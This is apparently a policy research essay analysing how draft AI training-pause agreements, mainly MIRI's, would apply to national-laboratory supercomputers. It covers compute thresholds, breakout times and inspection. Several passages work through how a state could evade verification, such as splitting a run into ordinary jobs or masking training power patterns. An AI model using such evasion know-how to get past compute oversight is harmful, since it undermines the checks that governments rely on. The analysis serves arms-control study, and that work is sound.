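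The laboratories would also need money to hire engineers. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's draft would cap funding for Genesis work in three offices at about $468 million. In late November, the laboratories were still operating at the previous year's funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. If, for illustration, an experienced engineer cost a laboratory $300,000 a year with overheads, hiring 500 would cost $150 million a year, almost a third of the committee's proposed cap. Selling AMD hours on Lux would not help much if AMD pays only what those hours cost the laboratory.

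Hiring could be slow even with the money. More than 400 university and philanthropy leaders discussed Genesis at a meeting in February 2026. The Department of Energy's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026) lists slow contracts and different working speeds among the obstacles to partnerships with industry. The participants were talking mainly about universities, but a laboratory that wanted to borrow a company's engineers for the length of a pause would have to negotiate similar questions about who owned their work.

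### The next laboratory machines

Oak Ridge's next large machine is Discovery, the successor to Frontier. Converge Digest reports that it will arrive in 2028 and open to users in 2029. It will have AMD MI430X accelerators, which AMD designed for both AI and scientific computing, and a network with more capacity than Frontier's. In Channel Post MEA's *HPE to Build Next-generation Supercomputer “Discovery” and AI cluster “Lux”*, HPE presents the design as a single architecture for both kinds of work. The Department of Energy is buying Discovery in the traditional way, as Electronics360 notes, so it should stay mainly a science machine.

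Argonne's Equinox and Solstice are closer to commercial AI clusters. The Department of Energy and NVIDIA announced them in October 2025 and planned 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell accelerators for Equinox and 100,000 for Solstice. Doudna, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, was due in late 2026 with NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin chips. None of the three was in the top ten of the November TOP500 list, as reprinted in Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). Any of them could be running anyway, since an AI machine can rank low or be left off the list.

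NVIDIA's accelerators and communication software are standard at many AI companies, so staff on these machines would have less to relearn than Aurora's staff. Solstice would add the most experience because it would have about as many accelerators as Meta used in its largest test. No science centre has reported experience recovering from faults in AI training at that size.

The Solstice plan included the cloud company Oracle as a partner, and the laboratory would gain less experience if Oracle's staff did most of the daily work. That plan could still change. Oracle was also part of the original announcement of Lux, but Lockwood notes that references to it disappeared around early 2026, and OLCF now operates Lux itself.

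### Genesis during a pause

These machines are used partly for AI training. According to Tom's Hardware, the executive order that created the Genesis Mission in November 2025 calls for training scientific foundation models, large models that can be adapted to many tasks, on federal data. One of the first projects on Lux is a "factory" for such models in materials science and manufacturing. Another uses AI agents to help design fusion power plants, and a third forecasts river flow and temperature in the Tennessee Valley. The fusion project could probably continue with existing models, but the model factory could not operate without training.

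Many scientific models are small enough to stay below any likely limit, but Lux can also train large ones. Outside partners must buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to use 3,200 accelerators for 18 days. With 16-bit numbers and the 33% utilisation that the Apertus team achieved, that would be about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit in one set of draft agreements. AMD's half of a year's hours would allow about ten times as much, slightly more than Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. AMD's customers can keep their work proprietary, so inspectors would need special access to find out what they were running.

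Oak Ridge would have to keep its training jobs small or use Lux only for simulation and inference, unless an agreement exempted approved scientific work. Staff would still repair nodes and maintain the Ethernet network, but they would lose much of the practice that makes Lux more relevant to AI than Frontier. Lux would also be an odd choice for ordinary simulations, because its double-precision score is about a sixth of Frontier's.

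Genesis also relies heavily on AI companies. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) names NVIDIA, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors in October. By late November, industry had promised $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other help. Companies could keep providing their existing models during a pause, but *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Genesis cannot work as quickly as planned without the companies' large AI supercomputers. *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, the energy official who directs the programme, has complained of a gap in the government's own AI supercomputing capacity. If the companies cut back, the laboratories could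 not easily make up the loss.

The Department of Energy now calls AI "Super Intelligence", according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). That label could also cause political trouble, because governments that had just agreed to a pause for fear of superintelligence might be reluctant to fund the programme under it. Gil calls Genesis "a decade-long endeavor", but it was a year old in November 2026, and Congress had not yet settled the budget for its second year. Nuclear stockpile stewardship has kept its funding for three decades, partly because the government still has weapons to maintain.

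## Draft pause agreements applied to scientific supercomputers

No government has agreed to a training pause, but several groups have drafted the terms of one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, produced one of the most detailed drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Both countries would have a veto on the coalition's Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues describe their numerical limits as guesses and acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

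### The limits in MIRI's draft

Under the draft, countries would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to submit their code and data to the technical body in advance and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before the run began. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

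These limits are low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Apertus 70B took almost seven times the limit.

The draft would also require any cluster with more computing capacity or accelerator memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold because a cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, even under optimistic assumptions. Their examples of covered clusters include "every supercomputer", which is nearly true, since three of El Capitan's 11,104 nodes together have more memory than 16 H100s.

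The draft has no general exemption for scientific supercomputers. The technical body could exempt particular activities it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and let them exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. A weather model might qualify, but either the United States or China could veto the exemption.

Large machines could stay where they are, under their current owners. Inspectors would need reasonable access, such as a site within 12 hours' travel of an international airport. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every chip in its covered clusters, with serial numbers where available, and then update the register at least every 90 days.

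Countries would also try to keep AI chips apart from other computers, which would be awkward at a science centre. According to Coles and colleagues, Alps connects its GH200s, AMD processors and three other kinds of accelerator through one network. El Capitan's chips combine processor and accelerator in one package. Scher and colleagues concede that separating AI chips is not strictly necessary.

The rules on broken chips could cause more trouble for repair crews. A broken accelerator would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage its parts without permission. Any planned transfer of chips would need approval and 14 days' notice. If returning a failed part to AMD counted as a transfer, the crew would need a large stock of spares or a special rule for routine repairs.

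### How long each machine would need

The time a machine needs to perform a given amount of training computation is

time = FLOP / (utilisation × peak speed)

El Capitan has 44,416 MI300A chips. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2026) cites AMD's peak figure of 981 trillion 16-bit operations a second for each chip. The machine therefore has a peak of about 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, equal to about 44,000 H100s. At 35% utilisation, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 18 hours.

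The table applies the same calculation to other machines. Aurora's peak is based on the 458 trillion operations per accelerator given in *AERIS* (2025), a study of a weather model trained on Aurora. The utilisation for Frontier comes from Oak Ridge's trillion-parameter test, and the one for Alps comes from Apertus. For LineShine, the table assumes the 24% utilisation that engineers reached on that machine with 32-bit numbers.

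| Machine | 16-bit peak (10^19 FLOP/s) | Utilisation | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 4.4 | 35% (assumed) | 18 hours | 8 days | 2 years |
| Aurora | 2.9 | 35% (assumed) | 27 hours | 11 days | 3 years |
| Frontier | 1.4 | 32% (small part of machine) | 2.5 days | 25 days | 7 years |
| Alps | 1.1 | 33% (long run) | 3.3 days | 33 days | 9 years |
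| LineShine | 1.1 | 24% (assumed) | 4.4 days | 44 days | 12 years |

The 35% utilisation assumed for El Capitan may be a little high. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumes 40% for commercial clusters, but Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran found that even plain 16-bit matrix multiplication reached only about 60% of the MI300A's peak, against up to 75% on the MI250X used in Frontier. If training lost the same share of the achievable speed on both chips, El Capitan's utilisation would be about 26%, and 10^24 FLOP would take 25 hours.

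Faults would lengthen the 18 hours to about 21 if El Capitan failed every 80 minutes, as tests suggested for Frontier, and each restart took 10 minutes. Dividing one model efficiently across the whole machine would be harder, but a violator could avoid much of that problem by using only part of El Capitan. Three ordinary jobs of 4,096 nodes, each within the 24-hour limit, would pass 10^24 FLOP.

In just over a year, El Capitan could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 13 times what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. Frontier would need about 300 days to perform 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP using the whole machine. A government could therefore break the agreement using the same machines on which engineers would practise during a pause.

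Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect danger, so exceeding it would not in itself produce a dangerous model. They say nobody knows what the dangerous level is. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. This is why they also want to restrict research.

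### Speed limits in other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits on training. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a limit of 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Aguirre (2025), both propose 10^27 FLOP. El Capitan would need two years to reach the highest limit, so that limit alone would hardly affect science centres.

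Koopmanschap and Barten also list a speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s for *A Narrow Path*. All five machines in the table exceed it if the limit applies to their 16-bit peaks. If it applies to the speed they would reach in training, only El Capitan and Aurora exceed it, and Aurora barely does. The legal status of Frontier and Alps would depend on how negotiators defined speed.

Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to the rate of computation used to produce a model's outputs, so it would not stop anyone from owning a faster machine. El Capitan's peak is less than half of that limit anyway. But Aguirre also suggests that AI chips in clusters above 10^18 FLOP/s should need regular permission from a remote overseer to keep computing. El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora and Alps all exceed that speed. If the permission system failed, their simulations could stop along with any AI work.

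### Machines without accelerators

Koopmanschap and Barten analyze only AI accelerators and leave general-purpose processors for later research. This simplifies their task, partly because general-purpose processors often lack the built-in security that remote monitoring would use. But it also excludes LineShine, which could exceed 10^24 FLOP in less than a week.

MIRI's draft agreement would cover LineShine. Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other chips, so they count the capacity of the whole cluster. By that measure, 33 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes would together exceed the 16-H100 limit.

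The draft's rules on chip production are less clear. Inspectors would track AI chips from the factory onwards, but member countries could trade other advanced chips freely among themselves. The definition of an AI chip may include hardware that somebody can "effectively" repurpose, but LX2 processors might not qualify. If they did not, China could make enough of them for a second LineShine without telling inspectors, and the monitoring rules would apply only when somebody assembled the cluster.

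Such a machine would at least be hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is roughly what 10,000 H100s draw. LineShine has about the same 16-bit capacity as those 10,000 H100s but drew 42 megawatts in its benchmark.

### Telling a simulation from a training run

Scher and colleagues would require continuous checks at every declared site. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared jobs to see whether the operator had described them honestly. They could also restrict how the chips work.

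One such restriction is to connect the chips with slow cables, so that an AI company could keep serving customers but could not easily train a model. This would work poorly at a science centre, because large simulations also need a fast network. Staff would also lose the practice in running fast interconnects that makes these machines useful for a restart.

Restricting numerical precision looks more promising, since many simulations use 64-bit numbers. If inspectors could limit El Capitan to ordinary 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, its highest speed would fall to about an eighth, based on figures from Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran. The same restriction would only halve LineShine's speed, leaving both machines at almost the same speed, about 5.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At 35% utilisation, either one could still pass 10^24 FLOP in six days. A precision limit would therefore give inspectors some extra time,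 but they would still have to check what the machines were doing. It would also slow legitimate work that combines simulation with AI, such as Livermore's fusion project.

### Inspecting El Capitan

El Capitan would be one of the hardest machines to inspect because it runs classified nuclear weapons simulations. The United States could not let Chinese inspectors rerun those jobs without giving them the programs and data. The draft allows more automation and less foreign access at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues recognize that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that different rules for different sites could seem unfair.

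Power measurements might be the least intrusive way to distinguish training runs from simulations, because the two usually have different power patterns. But the operator could disguise a training run with the same software and batteries that AI companies use to smooth their power draw. Detailed measurements might also reveal something about the weapons calculations.

The draft would require the operator to switch the machine off if inspectors could not get enough assurance. The United States would therefore have to choose between accepting foreign monitoring and losing El Capitan, its main computer for maintaining nuclear weapons without testing them. It could use its veto to get gentler rules for El Capitan, but China would presumably demand the same rules for its own military machines. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address sovereignty or how the two countries would check each other.

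The draft also provides for challenge inspections when there is credible evidence of a violation, but they would be of little use at Livermore. The Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States could block it. Even with approval, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and El Capitan could pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP in 18 hours. During the wait, inspectors could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. This might stop someone from removing a copy of the model, but it could not prevent the training. With a limit this low, only continuous monitoring would catch the violation in time.

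Some permitted work would also become difficult. The whole of El Capitan would pass 10^22 FLOP in about 11 minutes, and inspectors from both countries must be present at that level. Livermore would have to keep its AI models very small, get an exemption, or admit Chinese inspectors to approve each run.

### Would scaling studies be legal?

The draft's research rules matter for engineering skills because engineers get some of their best practice on scientific supercomputers by studying how to train language models. The draft's definitions list "parallelism strategies" among the methods used to create frontier models. A broad reading of that term would cover much of what Oak Ridge's researchers did when they divided a trillion-parameter model among thousands of chips.

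Article VIII, which contains the restrictions, does not use that phrase. It restricts improvements in training general-purpose AI if they would greatly increase a model's capabilities or reduce the computation it needs. It also restricts methods for training outside monitored sites. Running a known parallelism method on a new machine probably falls outside both rules. A new method that greatly reduced the computation needed for training could fall under the first.

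Article VIII has no minimum size, so it could apply even to work that stays below the computation limits. Oak Ridge's short trillion-parameter test used on the order of 10^21 FLOP, well below the level that requires approval. The technical body could still classify the work as restricted, then decide whether to supervise it or ban it. If it banned the work, countries could not allow anyone to fund, publish or teach it. The ban on teaching would especially damage skills, because retiring engineers could not pass on that part of their knowledge.

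*Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, is a less obvious case. It describes training a model of up to 350 million parameters on binary code, using 256 H100-class accelerators. The model would probably be legal because it was small and specialized. But the lessons about spreading training across 128 nodes could also help somebody train a general model, so a cautious regulator might treat the paper differently from the model.

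Weather models look safer. Scher and colleagues list climate modelling among the applications countries should encourage, and *AERIS* shows that researchers can train a weather model on the same machine that runs simulations. If the technical body let such a model exceed 10^24 FLOP, the engineers could keep practising long synchronous runs without building general-purpose AI. They would still get no practice with some problems specific to language models, and inspectors would have to check that nobody had substituted different data.

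The draft could also slow the loss of skills, because it restricts the design of faster and more efficient AI chips and the Executive Council could limit how many chips factories make each year. Engineers returning after a long pause might therefore find accelerators and clusters much like those they had left. However, science centres would have fewer new machines on which to practise bring-up.

### Skill or hardware as the limit on breakout

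Scher and colleagues consider the objection that keeping existing AI chips would make breakout too quick. If countries destroyed the chips and dismantled the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, giving other governments plenty of time to intervene. They prefer to keep the chips because existing AI services are valuable and they think monitoring can work. They discuss breakout time almost entirely in terms of hardware.

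Negotiators could instead choose the breakout time first and set the other limits to match. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked roughly this way and was meant to keep Iran at least a year from having enough material for a bomb. A careful negotiator would probably assume that the violator already had a skilled team and plenty of money. Preserving skills at science centres would then not shorten the estimated breakout time, because the estimate already includes those skills. But preserving them could still shorten the actual breakout time for a country that would otherwise lose its skilled people.

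How much preparation time mattered would depend on the length of the training run. CSCS needed about nine months after accepting its GH200 machine to get a large training job running reliably. If a violator needed as long to prepare El Capitan, preparation would take longer than training for any run below about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. For larger runs, the speed of the machine would matter more. Half the capacity of the two largest AI sites could perform 10^27 FLOP in about a month at 35% utilisation, so preparation there could take longer than training even for a very large run.

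The nine-month figure is illustrative, and the calculation leaves out the research needed to turn a large training run into a dangerous model. Even so, breakout time for a country that already has a fast machine depends on more than hardware, and the low limit in MIRI's draft makes the engineers more important.

The most practical reason to keep their skills is that verifying compliance with the agreement would require them. Someone who has run a large cluster is more likely to notice that a supposed weather simulation has the power pattern of a training run, or that the declared jobs do not account for all the network traffic. Scher and colleagues also want the technical body to develop better ways to monitor chips, which would be difficult without people who understand large machines.

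Skilled crews would also make it safer to resume training. One of the conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for ending the halt is an internationally monitored project that develops AI cautiously. A crew still learning to find silent errors would be poorly suited to run it. During the halt, science centres could give former AI engineers legitimate work. Scher and colleagues point to a similar effort begun in 1994, in which an international centre helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work so that they would be less likely to sell their knowledge.

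The argument against allowing scientific supercomputers during a pause is that inspectors can count chips but have no good way to measure engineers' skill. A country that left MIRI's agreement would have to give up or disable its large clusters during a 12-month notice period, but it would keep its engineers. If it later obtained new chips, secretly or by building its own factories, it could start with an experienced team. Rivals might also suspect that a country's well-funded science centre was a reserve for a future AI programme, and respond by expanding their own centres.

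This objection seems weaker for the United States and China than for other countries. Both already have many experienced AI engineers, and both would need inspectors they trusted to check the other side. A smaller country might have one scientific supercomputer and very few people who had trained a large model. The lack of skilled people could be the main source of delay there, and a programme to train more of them would shorten the breakout time much more than it would in the United States or China.
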